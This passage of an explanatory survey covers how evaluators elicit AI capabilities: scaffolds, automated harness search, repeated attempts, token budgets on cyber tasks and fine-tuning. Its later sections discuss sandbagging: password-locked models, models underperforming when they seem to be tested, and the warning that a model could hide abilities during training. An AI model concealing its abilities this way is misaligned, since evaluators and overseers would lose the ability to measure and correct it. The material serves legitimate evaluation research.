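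METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before testing it. It also tentatively suggested that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has done this well. That suggestion is based on one team's efforts with one 2023 model, and METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% and 62%

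Results on SWE-bench Verified soon showed a much larger difference for a model that had already been post-trained. Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with a Bash shell, a Python shell and a file editor. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.1% of the problems in this scaffold. The best public leaderboard entry known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 62.2%.

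The 29-point difference includes more than the effect of a scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues note that the top systems usually give the model more freedom or more computation, and build in knowledge of the benchmark. They may use separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and retrying. Extra computation could have a large effect. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab reached 57.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and CodeMonkeys, a system designed to use more computation on each problem.

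A third result suggests that much of the difference didn't require an elaborate system. The upgraded model solved 49% with Anthropic's scaffold, which had only a prompt, a Bash tool and the editing tool. That is 16 points above the low score, which was obtained with similar tools. Pimpale and colleagues ended each run after 50 messages, while Anthropic let the model continue until it decided it was finished or ran out of context, and it sometimes took more than 100 turns to submit a solution. The message limit may therefore have cut off runs that would have succeeded. Anthropic had also put a lot of work into its tool descriptions, and neither team measured these effects separately.

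Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation. They expected models to reach 90% in January 2028 with weak elicitation and around March 2026 with strong elicitation, so on their trend the extra work was equivalent to almost two years of model releases. For Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the January 2026 forecasts were closer, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put far less effort into eliciting performance on Cybench. If so, the small gap is weak evidence of how much further elicitation could raise scores.

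### Agents that write harnesses

Engineers traditionally improve a harness by reading failed runs, guessing what went wrong and changing a prompt or tool. In 2026 several groups automated this work. Another agent rewrites the software around the model that attempts the tasks, and that model's weights stay fixed.

Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness searches over whole programs. Each candidate harness is a Python file that controls what the model reads, what the system stores and retrieves, and how it organises repeated calls. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, studies earlier candidates and writes new ones, which the system tries on a set of search tasks. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. *HERO* (2026) rebuilt the method for four programming and database benchmarks, with GPT-5 writing the harnesses, and kept the original harness if no candidate did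 better.

The feedback given to the coding agent made a large difference. In Lee and colleagues' classification experiment, the best harness scored 41.3% on the search tasks when the agent saw only the earlier code and scores. Adding written summaries of the runs didn't help (38.7%), but giving the agent the full records raised the best score to 56.7%. Unlike a score, the full record shows which text the model had been given when it went wrong. The agent has to choose which parts to read, because one evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records.

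Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built a similar system, AHE, around predictions that it could check. It starts from a harness with a single command-line tool and can edit seven kinds of component, including the system prompt, the tools, long-term memory and "middleware", code that runs between the model's steps. Each round works as follows:

1. The model attempts every task at least twice in the current harness.
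2. A second agent reads the records and reports why each task succeeded or failed.
3. A third agent edits the harness. For every edit, it names the tasks it expects to fix and those it might break.
4. After the next round of attempts, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverts edits that didn't work.

The editing agent can't change the grader, swap the model or raise the model's reasoning setting, which rules out the easiest ways to inflate a score. It predicted about 51% of the tasks that improved after its edits, but only 11% of those that got worse.

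AHE raised GPT-5.4's score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% in ten rounds, which took about 32 hours. Codex scored 71.9% with the same model. Lin and colleagues then added the new components to the original harness one at a time. Memory alone raised the score to 75.3%, the new tools to 73.0% and the middleware to 71.9%. The new system prompt alone lowered it to 67.4%. The three gains sum to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3 because several components made the agent repeat the same checks and use up its turns.

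Without further changes, the evolved harness also raised the scores of other models, by 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 6.3 for Qwen-3.6-Plus and 5.1 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But these models attempted the same 89 tasks on which AHE had developed the harness. Tricks specific to those tasks could help any model, so these gains do not show that the harness works on new problems. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks AHE had not used, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, a difference of two problems in 500, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

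Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They divided a corrected version of Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for developing a harness with AHE, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the 34 test tasks, three models averaged 63.2% both before and after the harness was evolved. In another experiment, without access to the grader's tests, letting a model choose the best of its own five attempts in the original harness raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while evolving the harness with a comparable budget gave 67.4%.

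Wang and colleagues used a weaker version of AHE than Lin and colleagues had. They allowed five rounds instead of ten, with one attempt per task in each round, and switched off a component that collects ideas from public coding agents. With only 34 test tasks, they could also have missed a modest gain. Even so, AHE's 7.3-point gain is poor evidence that its harness is better in general. The system chose its best harness by scores on the same tasks used to measure that gain, and the small change on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with the flat result on the test tasks.

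### Results outside coding

The evidence that gains from automated search transfer is better in mathematics. Lee and colleagues had Meta-Harness design a harness that looks up similar problems in a collection of at least 500,000 solved ones. They used 250 olympiad-level problems for the design search, then tested the resulting harness on 200 new problems with five models. Average accuracy was 34.1% without any lookup and 4.7 points higher with the harness. They describe all five models as held-out, but they used one, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the harness. Without that model, the average gain is about 5 points.

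Most of that gain didn't depend on the automated search. A standard keyword lookup in the same collection raised the average by 3.4 points, so the discovered harness added 1.3 points more. The retrieved solutions may also contain ideas that the model wouldn't have found on its own, in which case the harness supplies part of the ability. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates of the test problems from the collection and checked the closest matches by hand, so the models were probably not copying finished answers. Badly chosen examples did harm here too. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 41.8% when it was given random solved problems.

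Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how far an agent gets and how efficiently it acts compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 on the 25 public games with a fixed harness. It averaged 59.3 when it could rewrite its stored notes during play, and 77.5 when it could also write new tools and instructions for itself. All three versions had the same limit of 2,000 actions. The agents wrote tools that compared successive screens or kept track of routes. GPT-5.6 Terra's score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100.

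In these runs the agent adapted the harness to each game while playing it, so the resulting tools might not help in other games. The gains show what an agent can achieve when it has time to adapt to a single problem and gets feedback from the environment on how well it is doing. An attacker working on one target may have the same advantages, and an evaluator who freezes the harness before the test would miss the gain.

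## Gains from more attempts and more computation per task

An evaluator can also let the model do more work on each task without changing the prompt, tools or scaffold. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement inference gain. The model can make separate attempts from scratch, reason for longer within one attempt, or try again after learning that its answer was wrong. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, was an early study of separate attempts, under the name "repeated sampling".

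### At least one success in k attempts

If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt and the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p=2\%$, the chance of at least one success in $k=100$ attempts is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. On a benchmark of only such tasks, a model that scores 2% with one attempt would score about 87% with a hundred.

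Now suppose the model has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is still 2%. Pass@100 is $1-0.96^{100}$, or about 98%, on the easier half and zero on the other, so the benchmark score is about 49%. An evaluator who knows only the average success rate can't predict the score from a hundred attempts.

The possible range is wider still, from 2% to 87%. If the model always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score stays at 2% however often it tries. The maximum for this average is 87%, because each increase in a task's success rate $p$ helps less than the one before. Raising $p$ from 0 to 2% adds 87 points to the task's pass@100, but raising it from 2% to 4% adds only about 12.

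Real success rates also vary between problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the 2025 model GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard maths problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems in total. If its chance of success had been 12.5% on every problem, it would have been expected to solve about 11 across the two runs. The comparison is rough because one run used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch AI's scaffold.

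In practice nobody knows $p$. An evaluator who runs a task $n$ times and sees $c$ successes could put $c/n$ into the formula, but the result would be too low on average. If one of five runs succeeds, for example, the formula gives a pass@5 of $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, even though those five attempts did include a success. A better method is to ask what share of all possible groups of $k$ runs contains at least one success. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures, so the estimate is

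$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With two successes in ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only failures, which gives a pass@5 estimate of 78%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average whatever the value of $p$. It comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) use it in their experiments at the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.

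The estimator works only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, so ten runs can't provide an unbiased estimate of pass@100. Ten runs may also fail to distinguish between the two invented benchmarks, whose pass@100 scores are 38 points apart. With 100 tasks and ten runs of each, the model would solve about two tasks more than once if every task had a 2% chance of being solved on each run, and about three if half the tasks had a 4% chance and the rest had no chance. That difference is too small to detect reliably.

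### Recognising the right answer

To benefit from a correct answer among many attempts, a user has to pick it out. Suppose that 2 of 100 answers are right.

With a reliable checker, the user can test all hundred attempts and keep one that passes. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, comes close to providing this, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, compare Lean with custom checking programs, which can accept wrong answers and reject right ones, and with human referees, who have to repeat their work for every new AI system. But the model has to write its Lean proof in a very demanding form, so it could find a correct argument and still fail the check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because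 Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it needs no checker. It works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, which can happen even when most attempts fail. If 30 of 100 attempts give the right answer and the other 70 are scattered over many wrong ones, the vote is correct. But if 40 of those 70 share one mistake, the vote is wrong, and extra attempts make that outcome more certain. The vote usually fails when only two of the 100 attempts are right. Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers match, which is difficult for programs because two that work may have hardly a line in common. McFadyen and colleagues avoided voting partly because several of their benchmarks had no clear rule for deciding when two results agreed.

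A learned judge is a model that rates or accepts answers. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. From 2 right answers and 98 wrong ones, it accepts on average 1.8 right and 4.9 wrong, so about 27% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted 0.1% of wrong answers instead, about 95% of the accepted answers would be right. The rarer correct answers are, the better the judge has to be at rejecting wrong ones.

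When the evaluator uses such a judge to grade the benchmark, the judge's mistakes inflate the score. If the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ wrong answers passes is $1-(1-f)^k$. McFadyen and colleagues used a small model to grade their version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and checked its grading against two stronger models. The small model had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false passes would add at most about 0.5 percentage points with ten attempts and 5 with a hundred.

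Their case for HealthBench, a test of medical advice, is weaker. The judge's errors there had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, but they argue that the errors cancel out because the judge was about as likely to score too high as too low. Such errors do cancel out in an average, but a best-of-ten score keeps only the highest score, which is more likely to be too high. An answer that deserves a score half a standard deviation below the pass mark would pass about 31% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass about 98% of the time. The actual inflation should be smaller, because the judge's errors tended to cluster on the same questions.

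Counting a software repair task as solved if any of ten attempts passes the benchmark's hidden tests overstates how much retries help a programmer who doesn't have those tests. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the evaluator reports a pass@10 of 97%, because the tests identify any repair that works. A programmer who picks one of the ten repairs at random still has only a 30% chance of getting one that works.

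McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and normally credited a run if any submission was correct, even when the model hadn't identified which one. When they credited only a single submission, such as the last, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a passing answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-bench Pro, where models kept a correct repair once they had found it. In a small pilot, a language model choosing among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

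### The FrontierMath Erdős runs

In September 2026, Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 unsolved conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and required a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

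Astra's score depended on how strictly Adamczewski and Bloom enforced the budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that the harness recorded as reaching the limit had actually cost 545 to 572 dollars. Astra solved a third conjecture in an attempt that cost 405 dollars, which was over the budget, so they removed it from the score. Astra could also see its remaining budget, and might have worked differently if that figure had not been too high.

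Epoch AI made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 405 and 1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 47 to 271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 154 to 249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

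The whole effort cost over 220,000 dollars, compared with roughly 20,000 for the benchmark run. The 14 successful attempts together cost about 4,600 dollars, so about 98% of the money paid for failed attempts.

These results resemble the invented benchmark on which half the tasks are out of reach. About 7% of the 192 attempts in the table succeeded. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, Astra would have solved about a dozen of the 61 conjectures at least once. Instead it solved five, two of them every time. An average cost per solution can therefore be misleading. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate it at about $10,000, based on a 3% success rate at $300 an attempt. But conjecture 74 cost less than $160 on average, and nobody knows what most of the others would cost.

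It's also unclear how much the number of attempts contributed. Every success on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, so more attempts at the original limit might have solved none of them. The larger budgets and changed set-ups may have mattered more than the extra attempts.

The 172 failures do not rule out that Astra could solve some of the other 56 conjectures. If all of them had the same success rate, 172 failures would put that rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence. But if Astra could solve a particular conjecture in one attempt out of five, it would still fail three times in a row about half the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Solutions from other people and systems show that more of the conjectures were solvable, but not that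 Astra would have solved them with more attempts.

### One long run, ten short runs and retries

McFadyen and colleagues compared several ways of spending extra tokens in one plain ReAct scaffold. They tested six models, ranging from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a run's history grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. In half the runs, the model was told after each submission whether it was correct or, on HealthBench, its score. In the other half, it was told only that its answer had been saved. A run ended when a model with feedback succeeded, when the tokens ran out, or when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row.

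The middle columns of the table show how many points the success rate rose from the first submission to the last useful one. The two right-hand columns compare one long run with ten separate runs that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain from retries, no feedback | Gain from retries, with feedback | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
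| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where it nearly tripled the gain. Besides the exam, only SWE-bench Pro showed a statistically significant effect of feedback on eventual success. Each "incorrect" rules out an answer, so McFadyen and colleagues left out the exam's multiple-choice questions, where a model could have worked through the options. Such feedback is more realistic for code, formal proofs and other tasks where the user can check the result than for unanswered research questions, where nobody can provide it.

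The pass@k formula doesn't apply to retries within a run, because they aren't independent. A model may have a better chance on the second try because it has learned from its mistake, or it may be stuck and keep submitting the same answer. On every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, at least 92% of runs without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself. A new run gives the model a chance to start with a different idea.

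Fresh attempts help only if each has enough tokens to finish. On Humanity's Last Exam, which the models answered without tools, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, or 22,000 each. On SWE-bench Pro, ten runs needed a total of at least 23 million tokens to overtake one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a more extreme case in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so one run with 100 million tokens could finish the task, but ten runs with 10 million each probably could not.

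Longer reasoning within a single answer also has limits. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per model call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that setting. They also cite research in which longer runs reduced performance. Splitting the budget into shorter runs does not always help either. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though the test had only 12 problems.

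### Token budgets on cyber tasks

In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported tests of older and newer models on private sets of cyber tasks, with unusually large budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens $T$:

$$S(T)\approx a+b\log_2 T.$$

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, $b$. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times the budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion. The pattern must eventually stop because the score can't exceed 100%.

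Longer tasks require more tokens, which helps explain this pattern. AISI found this relationship in both its own cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, measuring length by the time a task takes a skilled person. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a larger budget lets agents finish more of them. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens allowed models to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time.

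Those late successes were not expensive. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many attackers could afford. Evaluators spend more because they run many tasks several times. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most runs to finish, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that fail anyway. The most economical budget is the one where the cost per success is lowest, but an attacker who needs only one success might be willing to pay more.

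The token budget also changes the estimated time horizon. For the best models, AISI estimates an 80% horizon on cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the task set hasn't changed, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because AISI earlier gave the longest task as 12 hours. The results may not apply to other fields. Older models gained less from the extra tokens, and AISI notes that METR's findings suggest the rise may not continue on all software tasks.

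### Reading a plateau

Evaluators can plot success rate against token budget from one set of long runs. A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a success only at budgets of at least 3 million tokens. This assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit. METR could use this method for its GPT-4 agents in 2024 because it hadn't told the agents their budgets, so they couldn't adapt to them.

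If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling of the budget,

$$g=\frac{S(T_{\max})-S(T_{\max}/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

and treat the curve as flat if $g$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, Terminal-Bench scores were still rising for all six models at 10 million tokens, and AISI's shorter cyber tasks for all ten models at 50 million. HealthBench scores had levelled off for every model within 16,000.

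This threshold is very small for tests with so few runs. It corresponds to a rise of 0.3 points over the last doubling, or three more successes per 1,000 runs. The FrontierMath test had 12 problems with ten runs each, so a single late success would raise the score by 0.8 points and $g$ by 2.8, which could change the result from a plateau to a rising curve.

Even a real plateau can have several causes. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it made little progress, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. When AISI tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was still improving at 100 million tokens. On the longest of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, recent models succeeded almost every time with only 2.5 million tokens, which left little room for a larger budget to improve their results.

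The harness can also flatten a curve by stopping runs before the model has used its budget, through a limit on messages or time, or a rule against repeated answers. McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't fall, because they keep credit for any correct submission. Where such a curve is flat, the model may be replacing correct answers with wrong ones.

A plateau applies only to the range of token budgets and the way of using tokens that the evaluator tried. If the curve for The Last Ones had counted only complete successes, it would have been flat at zero up to 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, longer runs added almost nothing, but ten separate runs passed far more often than one. Noisy grading may explain part of that gain. The measured gain also depends on the starting budget. On Terminal-Bench, raising the budget from 7.3 million tokens, the top of the usual range, to 10 million added only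 1.3 points. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro when the starting budget is 1 million instead.

Plateaus also become outdated as models improve. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 32 runs of GPT-5 with dozens of runs of other models and concluded that further attempts by the models of the time would probably leave the share of problems solved below 70%. On the FrontierMath problems that McFadyen and colleagues used, newer models solved harder problems than older ones and did so more consistently.

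Readers often can't check any of this from a published score. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report results on their benchmarks, and 69% gave no token limit. An evaluator with the records can see how the failed runs ended. If many ran out of tokens, a larger limit might help. If most ended in repeated answers, the money would be better spent on fresh attempts or a different scaffold.

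## Gains from fine-tuning, and what a failed attempt shows

Unlike a better scaffold or a larger token budget, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The effect can be large. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's own post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. An evaluator can do similar training on a smaller scale, aimed at a single ability. If the fine-tuned model succeeds, it clearly has the ability. If it still fails, the evaluator has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or the training was inadequate.

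### Demonstrations and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning needs demonstrations, which are task prompts $x_i$ paired with good answers $y_i$ from people or another model. The training program goes through each answer token by token and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the next token more likely, given the prompt and the answer so far. It minimises the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,<t}).$$

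Pre-training minimises the same kind of loss.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score answers, but no good answers to copy. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a reward $R$, and the training program makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the weights move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

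where $y$ is the model's own attempt. If every attempt earns zero reward, this expression is zero and the model learns nothing.

To train a model to speed up slow programs, for example, an evaluator could collect fast versions written by engineers and use supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to work as the engineers did. The evaluator could instead use reinforcement learning with just a timer and some tests of the program's output. This can strengthen a method that no engineer would have used, as long as the model sometimes tries it.

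Either method can bring out an ability that prompting misses, because people may not find a prompt that works even if one exists. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who happened to write such prompts would have underestimated those models and might not have guessed why. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, and people can try only a tiny fraction of them. Fine-tuning avoids this search. The training program can calculate whether raising or lowering each weight would make a good answer more likely, so nobody has to know why the model was performing poorly.

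### The argument from failed fine-tuning

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a dangerous kind of task, the model still fails the test, and the evaluator concludes that it lacks the ability. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The training data show, or reward, a strategy that suits the model.
2. There are enough training data.
3. The optimisation converges, meaning that it finds the change in weights that the data call for.
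4. The model does not resist the training.
5. The test resembles the threat.

If the evaluator were 90% sure of each premise and the premises were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about 59%. If a premise is false, the model might still lack the ability, but the failed attempt would be poor evidence that it does.

Redwood Research doubts that human demonstrations always show a strategy that suits the model. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts. Training them to imitate the experts might remove a habit that works well for them. Human demonstrations also can't cover skills that people lack. For example, a model with an enormous knowledge of the internet might recognise who writes an anonymous account from the style, which a tester in a hurry would be unlikely to do.

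One reply is that people can take much longer than the model. A person could spend a week demonstrating something that an agent has to produce in five minutes. Reinforcement learning also lets the model find its own strategy, though there may be too many possible strategies to explore. Reinforcement learning still requires graders who can recognise good work. Otherwise, the model may learn to exploit their mistakes.

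Expert demonstrations are expensive, so an evaluator may have only a handful. Whether that is enough depends on what is preventing the model from succeeding. If the model has the skill but follows a simple rule, such as performing badly when it appears to be under test, Redwood Research expects a few examples to remove the rule. The cues that separate a test from real use contain little information, so training shouldn't need much data to override them. But if the model also has to learn to use an unfamiliar tool, a handful of examples may be too few, even if it has all the relevant subject knowledge.

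Even with suitable data, fine-tuning may not correct rare failures. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on 99 training tasks and 2 on the hundredth, because it underperforms there. Fixing that one task would lower the average loss by only about 1%, so training might not correct it. This matters if success on any one of the hundred tasks would be dangerous. Redwood Research also considers possible future models that learn during use by updating an internal memory. Such a model might be able to learn over a month because it had learned to do so over a few days, while training it directly on month-long tasks might never converge. Fine-tuning could then fail to bring out an ability that the model would show in use.

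Evaluators can partly check whether fine-tuning has converged by testing the model on its own training tasks. If it can't reproduce those answers, its failure on new tasks is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Evaluators can also train for longer. Greenblatt and colleagues got the best results by training on the same demonstrations many times, so an evaluator who stopped after one pass could mistake unfinished training for a missing ability.

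*Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model could recognise that evaluators are trying to elicit a dangerous ability and conceal that ability during training. The assumption that the model doesn't resist may then be false.

The last premise is that a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task. Evaluators usually can't test the harm itself, so they use what Redwood Research calls a proxy task, which resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. A failure on an easier part is more informative than a failure on a proxy that is harder than the real task, because a model that can't complete a necessary step can't complete the whole task alone. But a human attacker might do that step and leave the rest to the model. A proxy can be harder than the real task if, for example, it gives an agent two hours to break into a test network when an attacker could let it work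 for a month.

### Models with a known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how well a perfect elicitation method would do. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding abilities deliberately. They trained password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a weaker model otherwise. In simplified form, the training set is

$$D_{\text{lock}}=\{(x,\;y_{\text{weak}})\}\cup\{(\text{password}+x+\text{password},\;y_{\text{strong}})\}.$$

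The score with the password is the ceiling. The researchers then fine-tuned each model without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

The researchers used models with about 7 billion parameters and divided the problems for each task into four parts: 10% to train the weaker model, 40% to lock the stronger one, 30% for elicitation and 20% for the final test. The test sets had about 770 problems in coding and 2,500 in mathematics. The results are averages over three training runs.

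| Task | Locked model | Weaker model | Problems | Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Reinforcement learning from Pythia-1B's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,837 | Close to the ceiling | Recovered most of the ability |
| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | 12,500 | Close to the ceiling | Much less successful |
| Explaining faults in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | 3,726 | Well below the ceiling | Recovered most of the ability |
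| Multiple-choice questions | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | 15,439 | Close to the ceiling | – |

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice task needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a written answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. A choice among four options provides at most $\log_2 4=2$ bits, so 512 of them provide at most 1,024 bits, about as much as 128 characters of plain text, and one demonstration program can easily be longer than that.

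Explaining faults in code was the exception among the long tasks, and it supports the objection about unsuitable strategies. The ceiling came from a model trained on this task with a form of reinforcement learning, which did better than a model trained to copy the reference explanations. Adding more copies of those explanations didn't close the gap. Training on demonstrations from the reinforcement-trained model instead brought performance very close to the ceiling. An evaluator normally has no such demonstrations, because producing them requires a model that already shows the ability.

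Poor demonstrations also limited the results. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, did better than it did but often stayed far below their ceilings, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions from some of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

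The training tasks didn't have to match the test tasks exactly. The researchers fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from one area of a locked domain, such as a single group of mathematics topics, and performance usually returned in the other areas too. This worked even when each area had a different password. One model had both its coding and its mathematical ability locked, and demonstrations from either subject helped recover both. But demonstrations from a new subject, in which the model had never learned to underperform, were not very effective. This supports Redwood Research's warning that training on tasks too unlike the test may leave underperformance in place.

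### When the model has to find the answer itself

Reinforcement learning was less reliable than good demonstrations because it depends on how often the locked model succeeds by accident. In one method, called expert iteration, the model attempted 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts from each round. When fewer than 64 attempts were correct, they made up the difference with randomly chosen incorrect ones.

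If the locked model succeeds on 10% of attempts, all or nearly all of the 64 training examples in the first round will be correct. If it succeeds on 1%, about six will be correct. That is a tenth of the training examples, compared with a hundredth of the model's attempts, so the model is likely to improve and produce more correct answers in the next round. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 94% chance that none of the 640 attempts is correct, in which case the researchers would be training the model on a random selection of its own mistakes.

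This explains the weak result in mathematics. Pythia-1B is very bad at the subject, so a model that imitated it rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce. In an extreme test, the researchers locked models to output random tokens, and reinforcement learning could not recover the ability. In both cases, the password still revealed it. An evaluator who sees no progress in reinforcement learning should therefore check whether the model earned any reward. A few demonstrations can help it start. In the experiments, training on even mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often produced high scores in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

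*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 ICML paper, compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the weights, and included models with a more robust kind of lock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability, but activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the more robustly locked models. Prompting may have failed there because a prompt has to overcome the lock for hundreds of tokens in a program, but for only a single letter on a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who tested elicitation methods only on multiple-choice questions could therefore trust prompting too much.

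### Whether natural models resemble locked ones

The locked models underperform because researchers trained them to follow a simple rule about a password. In other models, an ability might be hidden for different reasons, and whether it appears might depend on the context in more complicated ways.

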